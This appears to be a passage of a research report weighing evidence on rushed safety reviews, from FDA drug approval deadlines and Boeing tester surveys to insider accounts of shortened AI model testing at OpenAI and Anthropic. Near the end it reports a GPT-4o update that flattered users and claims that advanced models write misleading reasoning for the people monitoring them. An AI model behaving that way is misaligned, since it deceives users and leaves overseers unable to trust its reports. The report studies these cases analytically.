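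| Later event | 2008 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn for safety reasons | 5.5 (1.3 to 27.8) | 6.9 (1.5 to 32) |
| New black-box warning | 4.4 (1.2 to 20.5) | 3.3 (1.2 to 8.7) |
| A dosage form discontinued | 3.3 (1.5 to 7.5) | 1.5 (0.8 to 2.9) |

The intervals are very wide because withdrawals are rare. If 2% of other drugs were withdrawn, an odds ratio of 6.9 would mean about 12% for those approved just before the deadline, with an interval from 3% to 39%. Moving two or three withdrawn drugs from one group to the other could change the estimate a lot, so the FDA's dispute over the data mattered.

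Drugs approved near the deadline could do worse even if nobody rushed, because reviewers may approve drugs they feel sure about early, while drugs that worry them are more likely to still be under review when the deadline arrives. Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for the disease, the year, the company's experience, priority status and how many drugs already treated the disease, and they matched similar drugs. They also compared drugs approved just before the deadline with drugs approved at the same stage of review before the 1992 law, and got similar results. This last check best addresses the possibility that worrying drugs take longer to approve, though it compares drugs from different decades.

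If rushed reviews cause harm, more of it may come from the drug's label than from the decision to approve the drug. Reviewers settle the label's wording at the end of the review, including who should not take the drug and what to watch for. FDA staff told the health department's inspector general in 2003 that they were rushing to finish labels as the target date approached. Carpenter and colleagues also found that the FDA was less likely to consult its outside advisers about a drug after it began working to target dates. It may have consulted them least about drugs approved just before the date, but that result was statistically significant in only one of two models.

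FDA researchers have continued to disagree. In *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings…* (2017), Schick, Miller and colleagues examined more than 200 drugs submitted since November 1997, of which 11 were later withdrawn for safety reasons and 30 received boxed warnings. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, how close a drug's approval came to the target date predicted neither outcome. But a study with 11 withdrawals can easily miss a doubling of the risk. Nardinelli helped write both this paper and the 2008 letter. The FDA has an obvious interest in the answer, as does Carpenter, who had already published the opposite result.

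Other researchers have used a simpler but less informative method, comparing drugs approved before and after the 1992 law. Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, again including Nardinelli, found no significant difference in the rate of black-box warnings in *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*. *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* found that, over as much as 16 years, about 27 of every 100 drugs approved after the law received a new black-box warning or were withdrawn, compared with 21 of every 100 approved before it. The study could not establish that the law was the cause. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the additional reviewers the law also brought, or from doctors' improvement at spotting side effects over the same years.

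There is strong evidence that target dates affected when the FDA approved drugs, and moderate evidence that they made some approvals less safe. The exact size of the effect on safety is too uncertain to rely on heavily.

### Approvals before the holidays

Reviewers may rush even without a formal deadline. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) looked for such rushes in 3,312 American drug approvals from 1980 to 2016 and 4,871 from the European Union, Britain, Japan, China and South Korea. December would have about 8% of approvals if they were spread evenly, but it had 15% in the United States and 21% elsewhere. Approvals also clustered in the last ten days of each month.

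No country seems to judge its regulator by the number of drugs approved by the end of December. The FDA reports its output for a year that ends in September. Cohen and colleagues think reviewers like to clear their desks before a natural break, and the holidays support them. American approvals rise in the week before Thanksgiving, but those in other countries do not. Approvals in China, Japan and South Korea rise in the week before Lunar New Year, while Western ones do not. (Japan has celebrated the new year on 1 January since 1873, so it is an odd country to include in that test.)

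Cohen and colleagues then counted reports of adverse events, such as hospitalisations and deaths, that doctors, patients and manufacturers suspected a drug of causing. Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports than other drugs approved for the same disease in the same year. The excess was larger after a slow year. When December's share of the year's approvals was nine percentage points higher, each drug approved in the US that December had about 10% more reports.

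These reports do not measure risk directly, because a safe drug that many people take can generate more of them than a dangerous drug that few people take. For American drugs, Cohen and colleagues adjusted for how widely patients used each one, and the difference remained. They also examined whether regulators save their hardest cases for December. Drugs approved in December were no more novel in their chemistry or how they worked, and had not been under review for unusually long.

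Companies might instead time doubtful applications for when reviewers are busy. To test this, Cohen and colleagues used the American application dates available after 1998 to work out when each review was due. Drugs due in December had no more reports than others, and perhaps slightly fewer, which is evidence against companies timing their applications this way. It also slightly weakens the case for a December rush, because reviewers who hurry in December should presumably hurry the drugs due that month as well. The two results are consistent only if due dates are a poor predictor of approval dates, which is plausible because many applications go back to the company at least once.

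The paper roughly estimates 1,400 deaths for each year's December approvals. About 77 drugs were approved each December in the United States and the EU, and a comparable drug drew about 1,200 reports. A 20% excess therefore amounts to about 18,500 extra reports, and 7.6% of American reports involve a death. Other assumptions raise the estimate to 9,000. Both figures count every suspected death as caused by the drug and omit unreported deaths, so they could be too high or too low.

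Cohen and colleagues do not claim that the December drugs did more harm than good. If regulators are generally too cautious, a looser standard in December might even help patients on balance. But, as the researchers point out, it would be strange to relax the standard only for drugs that happen to be finished before Christmas.

The holiday results are a reason for caution in blaming overseers when technical teams rush a review, because nobody ordered these reviewers to finish by December. An inquiry into one bad approval might find that the reviewer hurried and a minister was impatient, and wrongly conclude that the minister caused the hurry.

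### What faster approval is worth

Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, made the best-known case that the 1992 law was worth its risks. They estimated that faster access to drugs saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They also estimated that drugs that companies submitted under the law and later withdrew for safety reasons took at most 56,000 years of life.

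Philipson and colleagues used drug sales, rather than a count of patients who lived longer, to estimate how much buyers and manufacturers gain from a drug each year. They then calculated the value of receiving those gains sooner. The total was $14 billion to $31 billion, of which $7 billion to $11 billion went to drug companies. Dividing the total by $100,000 per year of life gives exactly the headline figure of 140,000 to 310,000 years, which therefore includes company profits converted into years of life. Counting only consumers' gains gives 70,000 to 200,000 years.

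The result also depends on valuing a year of life at $100,000. A later summary by Philipson and Sun put the safety cost at no more than $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion, or roughly $100,000 to $300,000 for each of the 56,000 years. At $300,000 a year, the gain of $14 billion to $31 billion would be worth only about 47,000 to 103,000 years of life, and the wide margin over 56,000 would largely disappear.

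In one respect the estimate of the losses favors critics of the law, because it attributes every such withdrawal to the law and counts no benefit from the withdrawn drugs. But it relies on the same kind of voluntary reports that Cohen and colleagues used, which miss most side effects. For Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck withdrew in 2004 because it caused heart attacks, those reports included 1,349 deaths. David Graham, an FDA safety scientist, and his colleagues compared patients on Vioxx with patients on similar painkillers and estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States. If 44% of these were fatal, as they assumed, at least 38,000 people died. At Philipson and colleagues' figure of 16.2 years lost per death, that is more than 600,000 years of life lost to Vioxx alone, over ten times their upper bound for all the withdrawn drugs.

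A senior FDA official dismissed Graham's estimate of deaths from Vioxx as the product of a mathematical model. Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't show that the deadline caused the deaths. The FDA approved Vioxx in May 1999, days before its six-month target, so it is one of the just-before-deadline approvals that Carpenter worries about. But the clearest evidence of heart attacks came from large trials that reported after the approval, and a few more weeks reviewing the original application might not have changed anything.

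One widely used drug can therefore determine whether the whole law looks like a success. Philipson and colleagues are surely right that faster access was very valuable, because delay hurts people who need a new drug. Their figures do not show whether the gain exceeded the harm. The figures also reflect the effects of the whole law, including the reviewers its fees paid for, and the extra staff would probably have produced some of the gain without any deadlines.

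### Patent examiners with less time

In a 2017 study, the legal scholars Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman came close to observing the same reviewer doing the same job with more time and then with less, which none of the drug studies can do. They followed individual examiners at the US patent office, who decide whether an invention is new enough to deserve a patent, through their promotions. The office expects examiners to work faster after each promotion, and the most senior get about half as long per application as the most junior.

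With less time, examiners searched less thoroughly for earlier inventions and granted more patents, and the additional patents were of below-average quality. Promotion also brings experience and seniority, which could make examiners more lenient, but the drop in searching suggests that having less time was at least part of the reason they granted more.

Patent examiners err towards granting because the burden of proof is on them. An applicant is entitled to a patent unless the examiner can give a reason to refuse it, and finding a reason takes work. A drug company, by contrast, has to show that its product is safe and effective, so a hurried FDA reviewer ought to err towards refusal. Cohen and colleagues suggest this may not happen because the public and politicians notice how many drugs the agency approves, companies and patients protest at once when it refuses one, and the harm from a bad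 approval may take years to appear. The drug studies can't test this properly because they include only approved drugs, so they wouldn't show whether haste also made reviewers reject good ones.

### From drugs to AI models

A deadline makes little difference to a drug that is clearly good or clearly bad. It matters when a question about the drug is still open as the date arrives, and the studies by Carpenter and by Cohen are attempts to measure what happens to such drugs. A minister cannot use them to estimate how much safer the average drug would be if every review took another month, since most decisions would probably be the same. No one can apply the 20% figure from the December drugs to an AI model whose testers lost a week.

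By the time an FDA review begins, a drug has usually been through five to ten years of human trials, so a shorter review mostly leaves less time to read the evidence and write the label. In AI, a shorter testing window leaves less time for the experiments, so each lost day could do more damage. However, unless a company has published a model's files, it can withdraw the model far faster than Merck withdrew Vioxx, which stayed on sale for five years.

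It would also be hard to repeat these studies for AI. The FDA approves dozens of drugs a year, each with a fixed formula, a dated approval and years of reports from doctors. AI companies release far fewer major models and keep changing them after release, and nobody keeps a comparable record of which version harmed whom. If someone used a model to help plan an attack, investigators might never learn which one. The worst harm might also happen only once, so statisticians would have no cases of it to study beforehand.

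The patent result may carry over best to AI testing, because it depends more on who bears the burden of proof than on the product being reviewed. A company that has set a launch date will usually launch unless its testers find a problem. If the testers run out of time first, the company releases the model, much as an examiner grants a patent when there is no time left to look for a reason to refuse it.

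## Surveys of safety staff and experiments on time pressure

The simplest way to learn whether reviewers felt pushed, and by whom, is to ask them, because approval dates can show only that a review was rushed. In November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the 737 MAX, Boeing surveyed the employees who did delegated testing for the agency. A whistleblower later gave the results to Congress, and the U.S. House of Representatives (2020) published Boeing's slides about them in a hearing record.

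### Boeing's delegated testers

Of the 523 employees who had replied by 28 November, 39% agreed with the statement "I encounter situations where I perceive potential undue pressure". Most of these employees had encountered a few such situations, and 4% of them, or about eight people, encountered them frequently. Of all respondents, 24% had experienced undue pressure from outside their own reporting line. While 90% were comfortable raising the matter with their managers, 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. If everyone answered both questions, at least 19% were comfortable talking to their managers but still worried about the consequences of reporting. Perhaps they would mention a problem to a manager they knew but were wary of making a formal report.

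The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* says the 39% of employees believed they had experienced undue pressure. That is stronger than the question's wording, which asked about situations they perceived as potential pressure. When the committee asked Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive at the time, about the figure, he replied that 97% of employees understood how to report undue pressure.

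Boeing's definition of undue pressure was also broad. It covered threats and managers shopping around for an employee willing to approve something, but also giving people too little time for their work. An overworked engineer could therefore answer yes even if nobody wanted a particular result. In their comments, employees complained about workload and schedules, and attributed their concerns to senior managers more often than to their direct managers. Some also had conflicting jobs, because Boeing asked them to develop a new way of showing that a design met the rules and then to approve it for the FAA.

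The comments singled out the 787 and Boeing's services division as areas of concern, and the slides don't list the MAX among them. The survey is weaker evidence about the MAX than the committee's use of it suggests, but it may have detected a real problem with the 787. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $1.2 million to settle allegations, dating back several years, of undue pressure on these employees at its 787 plant in South Carolina, according to Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated Workforce* (2022).

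The FAA heard much less about pressure when it interviewed about 50 of the employees between August 2016 and January 2017. According to Boeing, the agency found no case of undue pressure that the company had left unaddressed. This is consistent with the survey, since some employees commented that they dealt with pressure themselves and saw no need to report it. Employees may also have been more candid on a questionnaire than in an interview with their regulator.

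Boeing repeated the exercise in 2019 and 2022, sending each survey to about 1,000 employees. The share who perceived interference fell from 40.1% to 13.9%, and the share worried about retaliation fell from 37.1% to 24.1%. But Boeing ran the 2019 survey itself, while an outside firm ran the later one with questions the FAA had helped write. The starting point is also unclear, because Gates's *Boeing reports safety oversight improved, though some engineers remain wary* gives 44% for undue pressure in 2019. A single question in the 2022 survey is better evidence of improvement because it avoids the change in wording. About 49% thought interference had become less of a problem, 6% thought it had got worse, and the rest saw no change.

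Eugene Soltes, the Harvard professor who ran the 2022 survey, told Gates that about 20% of employees at any large multinational fear retaliation. Mike Dostert, a retired FAA safety engineer, called Boeing's 24% "a terrible result". Dostert's standard seems more suitable because these employees' job is to object, whereas an ordinary company can function with a fifth of its staff afraid to do so. An expert panel later found that some of these employees still doubted they could report problems without retaliation. The FAA published the panel's report, which was based partly on more than 250 interviews.

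Between the two company surveys, the FAA interviewed 32 employees from a workforce of about 1,400 and reported that 35% of them (11 people) had voiced concerns about their independence, according to Aviacion al Dia's *FAA probing whether Boeing employees being pressured* (2021). Even if the FAA chose them at random, the share across the workforce could plausibly have been from 20% to 52%.

### The regulators' own staff

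The FAA also commissioned a survey of its own safety division after the MAX crashes. Mitre, an outside research organisation, sent it to 7,100 employees between October 2019 and February 2020, and about 25% replied. According to FlightGlobal (2020), 49% disagreed that the agency bases its safety decisions on data regardless of outside pressure. However, 69% were comfortable reporting safety concerns.

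Staff told Mitre that manufacturers pressed FAA employees in the field to meet production deadlines, and went to senior leaders or Congress when an employee resisted. ReGen had done the same with its knee implant at the FDA. FAA head Steve Dickson told Congress that the agency would set up a way to report concerns confidentially and without punishment, according to Lincoln Daily News' *FAA employees report industry pressure* (2020).

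The 49% figure reflects opinions about the whole agency, given while the MAX was grounded and the FAA was under heavy criticism. An employee who had never felt any pressure could have formed that opinion from the news. Asking respondents what has happened to them personally is usually more informative.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, contacted 5,918 FDA scientists for its 2006 survey, and 997 replied. Of those, 18%, or about 180 people, said that someone had asked them, for non-scientific reasons, to "inappropriately exclude or alter technical information" or their conclusions in an FDA document. Such a request is close to the most serious form of undue pressure.

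Larger figures from the same survey are less useful because hundreds of scientists could have had the same notorious case in mind. For example, 61% knew of cases in which political appointees had improperly involved themselves in FDA decisions, and 60% knew of cases in which companies had improperly got a decision changed or tried to. It is more worrying that 36% felt unable to raise public health concerns even inside the agency without fear of retaliation.

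The mood had improved by 2011, when 997 scientists again replied. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Voices of Scientists at the FDA* reports that 25% more respondents than in 2006 thought the agency was protecting public health effectively. In 2018 the group surveyed scientists at 16 federal agencies, but only 354 of the 9,378 people it contacted at the FDA replied (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2019). Their answers were mostly favourable, and In Vivo's *FDA Scientists Give Leadership High Marks; Some Worry About Industry Influence* reports that 65% felt their direct supervisors would back them on politically contentious positions.

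The group believed the Trump administration was politicising science more than its predecessors had, so the FDA's good marks are some evidence that the group didn't design its surveys to get the answer it wanted. But the response rate was 3.8%, which makes those marks as doubtful as bad ones would have been.

### The people who did not reply

Most of these results could have been different if everyone had responded. In the table below, the lowest possible share assumes that no non-respondent would have given the answer shown, and the highest assumes that all of them would have.

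| Survey | Asked | Replied | Answer | Share of replies | Possible share of everyone asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing, 2019 | about 1,000 | 60% | Perceived interference | 40% | 24% to 64% |
| Boeing, 2022 | about 1,000 | 71% | Perceived interference | 14% | 10% to 39% |
| FAA, 2019–20 | 7,100 | 25% | Disagreed that decisions are data-driven regardless of pressure | 49% | 12% to 87% |
| FDA, 2006 | 5,918 | 17% | Someone asked them to alter or leave out findings | 18% | 3% to 86% |
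| FDA, 2018 | 9,378 | 3.8% | Supervisor would back them | 65% | 2% to 99% |

Boeing's slides on the 2016 survey leave out how many employees received it. If about 1,000 did, as in the later surveys, the share of all recipients who perceived potential pressure could be anywhere from 20% to 68%, compared with 39% of respondents.

The extremes are unlikely, but it is hard to say whether the results are too high or too low, because employees with a grievance have more reason to respond and frightened ones have less. Aviation Week notes that Boeing seemed to be analysing its 2022 answers by location and job function, and an employee in a small office might worry that managers could work out who had complained. That worry would be greater at an AI company with a testing team of 20 or 30 people.

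The number of complaints is more reliable than the percentage because it doesn't depend on what people who didn't respond thought. About 180 people at the FDA said in 2006 that someone had asked them to distort their work, and about 100 of Boeing's delegated testers perceived interference in 2022. An overseer should want to know what happened in those cases, even if they were a small share of the total.

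### Checking work against the clock

People can feel hurried and still do good work, so researchers have run experiments to test whether time pressure affects the results. In *Time Pressure* (2014), Mäntylä, Petersen and colleagues gave 54 software engineering students in Finland written requirements for a cash machine and an online shop. The students designed tests for each system while looking for defects in the requirements, such as a missing rule for what happens when the machine runs out of money. Most did one task under time pressure and the other without it, and the experiment produced 97 results in total.

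The experiment created time pressure by scaling students' points according to how quickly they finished. Finishing in 5 minutes multiplied the points earned by 1.8, finishing in 45 minutes left them unchanged, and finishing in 85 minutes cut them to a fifth. The points counted for little in the course, but the students still sped up and reported feeling rushed.

Hurried students found 4.32 defects on average, compared with 4.77 for the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The hurried students' tests were just as good. They found 5.90 defects per hour, compared with 4.33 for the others, and this difference was statistically significant. Mäntylä and colleagues concluded that any loss came from having less time, since the pressure did not seem to make the students less capable.

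*More testers* (Mäntylä and Itkonen, 2013) reports an earlier experiment in which 130 participants tested software by hand. Those under time pressure each found significantly fewer defects, but more per hour. For the same total effort, several hurried testers working separately would have found 71% more defects than unhurried ones, because different people notice different things, though someone would then have to sort out the duplicates. Mäntylä and colleagues point out that conditions for the two groups were not equal, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

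In an experiment with 179 professional auditors that Mäntylä and colleagues describe, time pressure similarly made them more efficient but less effective. In another accounting experiment, people with a lot of relevant knowledge did better under pressure and those with little did worse. The Finnish students showed a hint of the same pattern, though it could be chance. Under pressure, those with work experience found 4.8 defects instead of 4.2, while those without it found 4.1 instead of 5.1. *Reviewing Literature on Time Pressure in Software Engineering and Related Professions* (2017) suggests that time pressure harms experienced workers less and complex tasks more. A short testing window may therefore do more harm at a company that has lost its experienced testers.

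Defect counts can miss a change in what testers look for. Testers tend to write more tests that check whether a program meets its specification than tests that try to break it. This is a form of confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence for what one already believes. *A controlled experiment on time pressure and confirmation bias* studied the habit in 42 Finnish graduate students, and *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) reports that time pressure did not make it significantly worse. But Salman, Turhan and colleagues (2023), in *Confirmation bias and time pressure*, combined an original experiment with three repetitions and found that it did. Small experiments can easily miss such an effect, so the null result for the Finnish students is only weak evidence that time pressure is harmless.

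Because of this bias, a hurried safety team may drop the tests most likely to fail while still running as many tests and reporting as many passes as before. Counting the completed tests would not reveal the omission.

Evidence from real software projects is mixed. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 102 papers and found that most of the high-quality studies reported more output and lower quality under time pressure. In one set of projects, where pressure was measured by how many tasks people were doing at once, the expected number of defects was 47% higher at the greatest pressure than at the least. At another company, rushed projects had no more defects than the rest.

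### Haste and fear

The students' deadline differed from the pressure in the staff surveys because nobody cared which defects the students found. The scientists who told the Union of Concerned Scientists that they had been asked to alter their conclusions may have had plenty of time, so a longer testing window would not have helped them. Protection from retaliation would not help a tester whose manager is unafraid but who has only two days to finish the work.

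Time pressure might even make people more candid. In an experiment that Kuutila and colleagues describe, people under time pressure were more willing to report bad news and felt more personal responsibility for doing so. But their reports are only useful if someone listens, and a researcher who observed a company for 19 months found that its decision-making board came to ignore valid objections because it had begun to value speed over making the right decision.

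Writing down reasons for a decision may help. In another experiment in the review, people choosing software to buy searched for information best when they were under time pressure and also had to justify their choice in writing. This result is only suggestive for safety testing, but writing down a reason takes little time.

### Estimating a finding rate

The formula for the best testing window depends on λ, the rate at which testers find a flaw. The Finnish experiment can illustrate how to estimate such a rate, because Mäntylä and colleagues reported defects in total and per hour. Their averages imply that hurried students worked for about 44 minutes and the others for about 66. The first 44 minutes therefore produced 4.32 defects, and the next 22 produced only 0.45 more.

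Suppose time pressure affected only how long students spent, and each student could find a limited number of defects, each turning up at a constant rate. The rate that fits both averages is about 2.6 per hour. By this estimate, after 44 minutes students had found 86% of the defects they could find, and after 66 minutes they had found 95%.

The estimate is fragile because it rests on the difference of 0.45. The paper's confidence interval implies that students could have found as many as 1.4 more defects in the extra 22 minutes, or none. If they found 1.4, the rate is only 0.8 per hour, and hurried students had found less than half of what they could. A manager with these results would not know whether the extra time would uncover a third more defects or none.

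The students' rate also can't be used to estimate how fast testers find dangerous abilities in an AI model. The students soon ran out of defects they could spot, but Charnock and colleagues point out that AI testers may need more than three weeks to design new tests that go beyond the obvious weaknesses. The finding rate could therefore fall once testers have found the obvious weaknesses and rise again when the new tests are ready. A company that looked only at the first two weeks could stop testing too early.

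Even if the rate were constant, one AI test would give only a rough estimate of it. Suppose outside testers first get past a model's safeguards on day five. The best estimate of λ is then 0.2 per day, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.005 to 0.74. In the earlier example with L at 1,000, the best window is 15 days at a rate of 0.2, but it ranges from zero to 37 days across the interval.

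Ten such tests, averaging five days to the first serious finding, would narrow the range to between 10 and 24 days. An overseer and a technical team could still disagree within that range. The records would have to cover comparable models and include the hours testers worked as well as calendar days. They would also have to include tests that found nothing, because leaving those out would make testers look faster than they are and shorten the recommended window.

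## Insider accounts from AI companies

AI companies rarely publish how long their testers took to find each serious flaw, so outsiders mostly learn about rushed tests from insiders. The best support for an insider's account is a company document, particularly one in which the company admits a mistake. Named witnesses risk their reputations and sometimes money. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in 2024 that he had refused to sign an exit agreement barring him from criticising the company, although refusing could have cost him shares worth about $1.7 million. Several unnamed sources may confirm one another, or they may all have heard the story from the same colleague. If the company confirms an embarrassing account, little doubt remains, but a denial is weaker evidence because the company has an obvious reason to deny it.

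News reports often mix disputes over testing time with disputes over whether to release or train a model at all. The table separates them.

| Account | What people disagreed about | Support | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing test in India, 2022 | Skipping a safety review | Named witness, relying on colleagues | Microsoft denied it, then confirmed it |
| GPT-4o launch, May 2024 | Testing time | Several unnamed sources | OpenAI denied cutting corners |
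| Jan Leike's resignation, May 2024 | Priorities and computing power | Named witness | OpenAI's chief executive largely agreed |
| OpenAI's newest models, April 2025 | Testing time | Eight unnamed sources | OpenAI defended its faster tests |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Whether to release | Company document | OpenAI admitted a mistake |
| David Robinson's resignation, October 2026 | Pace of launches | Named witness | OpenAI said it slows down when it needs to |
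| Unreleased models, November 2026 | Whether to release or train | More than two dozen unnamed sources | OpenAI and Anthropic said they may slow down |

### The Bing test in India

In 2022 OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, had a joint safety board to review new models before public release. Kokotajlo told the New York Times he had learned from colleagues that Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. By his account, the board found out through reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop a wider launch.

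Microsoft's spokesman at first said the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After the article appeared, the company confirmed that Bing had tested an early version of GPT-4 there and the board had not reviewed it beforehand. OpenAI said only that it was proud of its safety record. Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, adds that the company's independent directors learned of the breach when an employee stopped one of them on the way out of a six-hour board meeting.

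Kokotajlo's secondhand account therefore proved more accurate than Microsoft's flat denial, even though Microsoft had access to its own records. The problem he described was that Microsoft bypassed the people entitled to object, not that testing was too short. Those people had no chance to ask for more time, so nobody had to overrule them.

### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. That July, three people familiar with the matter told The Washington Post that leaders had set the date and that safety staff had felt pressed to hurry through a new testing procedure for catastrophic risks. The company invited employees to a launch party before testing began, and staff did the tests in a single week. One of the sources said, "We basically failed at the process."

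A member of the testing team told the newspaper that a week had been enough to complete the tests, but that this was not the best way to work. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had not cut corners, though she acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The two sides roughly agree on what happened but disagree about whether it was good enough. The launch party proves little, since any company plans events around a date it hopes to meet. It would be more useful to know whether leaders would have moved the launch if the tests had gone badly.

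In September 2024 the Wall Street Journal, again relying on unnamed sources, reported that safety staff had worked 20-hour days and had no time to double-check their results. It also reported that an analysis after the launch found that GPT-4o exceeded an internal standard for persuasion. OpenAI's August safety report had rated the model's text just inside "medium" for persuasion, a level at which the company's rules allowed release. If both accounts describe the same result, the hurried test missed something real, though it would not have stopped the launch. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of abilities its framework tracks.

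### Days in place of months

The Financial Times' eight sources made the broader claim in April 2025 that short tests had become normal at OpenAI. Some testers had less than a week with o3, which the company released that month. Another complaint concerned the scope of the tests. OpenAI had said it would train special versions of its models on specialist data to test how much they could help someone make a biological weapon. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the newspaper found that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. The published safety report for o3-mini, a smaller model, supports part of this complaint, since it gave such a result for GPT-4o and none for anything newer.

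The sources also objected that OpenAI tested "checkpoints", or unfinished versions, instead of the final models. A former technical employee called this bad practice. OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. That may well be true, but a small change in training can greatly affect one dangerous ability while barely affecting the rest. Rerunning a few of the most important tests on the final version would be an easy way to check.

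City AM quotes Kokotajlo's complaint that the companies are "all in a rush", but he had left OpenAI a year earlier and had not seen the tests. METR, an outside group that tested o3 before its release, gave the report better support. It wrote under its own name that it had tested the model "in a relatively short time" and that more effort would probably have led to better performance.

OpenAI mainly defended its shorter testing by saying that automation had made its tests faster. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems at the time, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. In the testing formula, the chance of missing a flaw depends on the rate at which testers find flaws multiplied by the number of days. Six days can therefore match 180 only if automation makes testers 30 times as fast. Software can easily achieve that for tests that put thousands of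 fixed questions to a model and mark the answers. It is much harder for laboratory studies or for experts probing a model by hand, and people still have to think of new tests.

However, 180 days is probably the wrong comparison. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it said it had spent six months making the model safer and more aligned. That work included fixing faults as well as finding them, and the testers were developing many of their methods for the first time. If they spent a third of that time looking for dangers, automation would need to make testing 10 times as fast, which is more believable.

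One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. If finding such an ability takes 60 days on average and the finding rate is constant, a six-day test would catch it about 10% of the time. Testers working 10 times as fast would catch it 63% of the time, but would still miss more than a third of such abilities. OpenAI could have answered its critics by running its automated tests on GPT-4 and publishing how many of the known dangers the tests found within a week.

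The framework OpenAI published days later includes a clause on lowering safeguards to keep up with a rival. The clause concerns protections on a finished model and does not shorten any test, although it can look like part of the same retreat. OpenAI would also have to announce that it had used the clause, but it had no duty to announce that it had shortened its tests.

### An update that felt slightly off

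OpenAI itself supplied the best-documented case of managers releasing a model despite testers' doubts. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, and the new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and endorsed impulsive plans. The company began withdrawing it three days later.

In an account published in early May, OpenAI said that the update had done well in automated tests and that users in a small trial had liked it, but some expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company had no specific test for flattery, so it had to choose between the favourable results and the testers' impressions. It relied on the results, and later wrote that "this was the wrong call".

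This was an override, and apparently an honest one. The testers were in a similar position to Roger Boisjoly, who could not quantify his concern about Challenger's O-rings. The episode weakens the defence OpenAI had made of its automated tests two weeks earlier. Those tests were fast, but they could not detect a fault that nobody had written a test for, even though a few people could notice it by using the model. Still, a longer testing window might have changed nothing, since the experts had already noticed the problem.

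### Disputes that more days would not settle

Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, led the company's research on controlling future AI systems more capable than people. Leike announced his resignation two days after GPT-4o's launch. His public explanation did not mention the GPT-4o tests, although reports have often linked his resignation to the launch. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power, although OpenAI had promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023. Altman replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do. The account is strong because Leike gave it under his own name and had direct knowledge, and Altman, the chief executive, did not contradict him. However, it supports a complaint about long-term research, which another month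 of testing GPT-4o would not have resolved.

David Robinson's complaint concerns testing more directly. Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) reports that he helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of advanced models, so he was well placed to know what those reports left out. In The Atlantic in October 2026, he wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking enough care. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. These accounts can both be true, because a company might halt a launch when tests turn up something alarming and still give its staff too little time to search properly before other launches. Reuters' account of the essay describes the company's culture but doesn't identify a particular launch at which managers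 cut a test short.

Robinson disagrees more deeply with "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards when problems appear. He wants precautions more like those in nuclear power and aviation. OpenAI is counting on a smaller L in the formula. The practice worked for the flattering update, but the Hugging Face breach of July 2026 shows its limits, because it happened before there was any release to withdraw.

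By November 2026, the debate had shifted to whether some models should be released at all. Mills (2026), in *AI employees sound alarm*, cited more than two dozen people familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believed that the companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

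The agreement of two dozen sources is good evidence that the debate is real. It is weaker evidence of how many employees share the fear, since the two companies have thousands of staff and the worried ones have more reason to call a reporter. Neither company denied in its reply that the employees are afraid. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us".

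Longer tests might not reassure these employees. Researchers told Mills that the most advanced models show less of their reasoning and sometimes write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Testers of such a model could have all the time they asked for and still not know whether to trust a clean result. The formula for the best testing window cannot help here, because it only gives a release date and assumes that the product will come out eventually. If the harm that tests cannot rule out is greater than the model's total value, no length of testing makes the release sensible.

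Keeping a model inside the company does not remove all the risk. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports a briefing in which Alan Chan of GovAI, an AI policy research institute, said that companies often run new models internally before much safety testing and without the usual safeguards. OpenAI has acknowledged that it deliberately left safeguards off in the test that led to the Hugging Face breach. Testers have a sound reason to do this, but the testing itself then has to be secure. A testing window that ends at public release also does not account for the weeks in which a company's own staff have been using the model.

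Anthropic's change of February 2026 also concerned training. Its safety policy had committed it to pause if a model's abilities exceeded the protections it had ready. The company dropped that commitment, which it considered one-sided, and Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that it made little sense to bind itself while competitors continued. The evidence is strong because the policy was published and a named executive explained the change. Kaplan's reasoning fits the racing models, in which one firm slowing down alone adds little safety. Critics can fairly reply that a promise to stop is most useful when a company has strong reasons not to stop, and that Anthropic gave up its promise as the race intensified.

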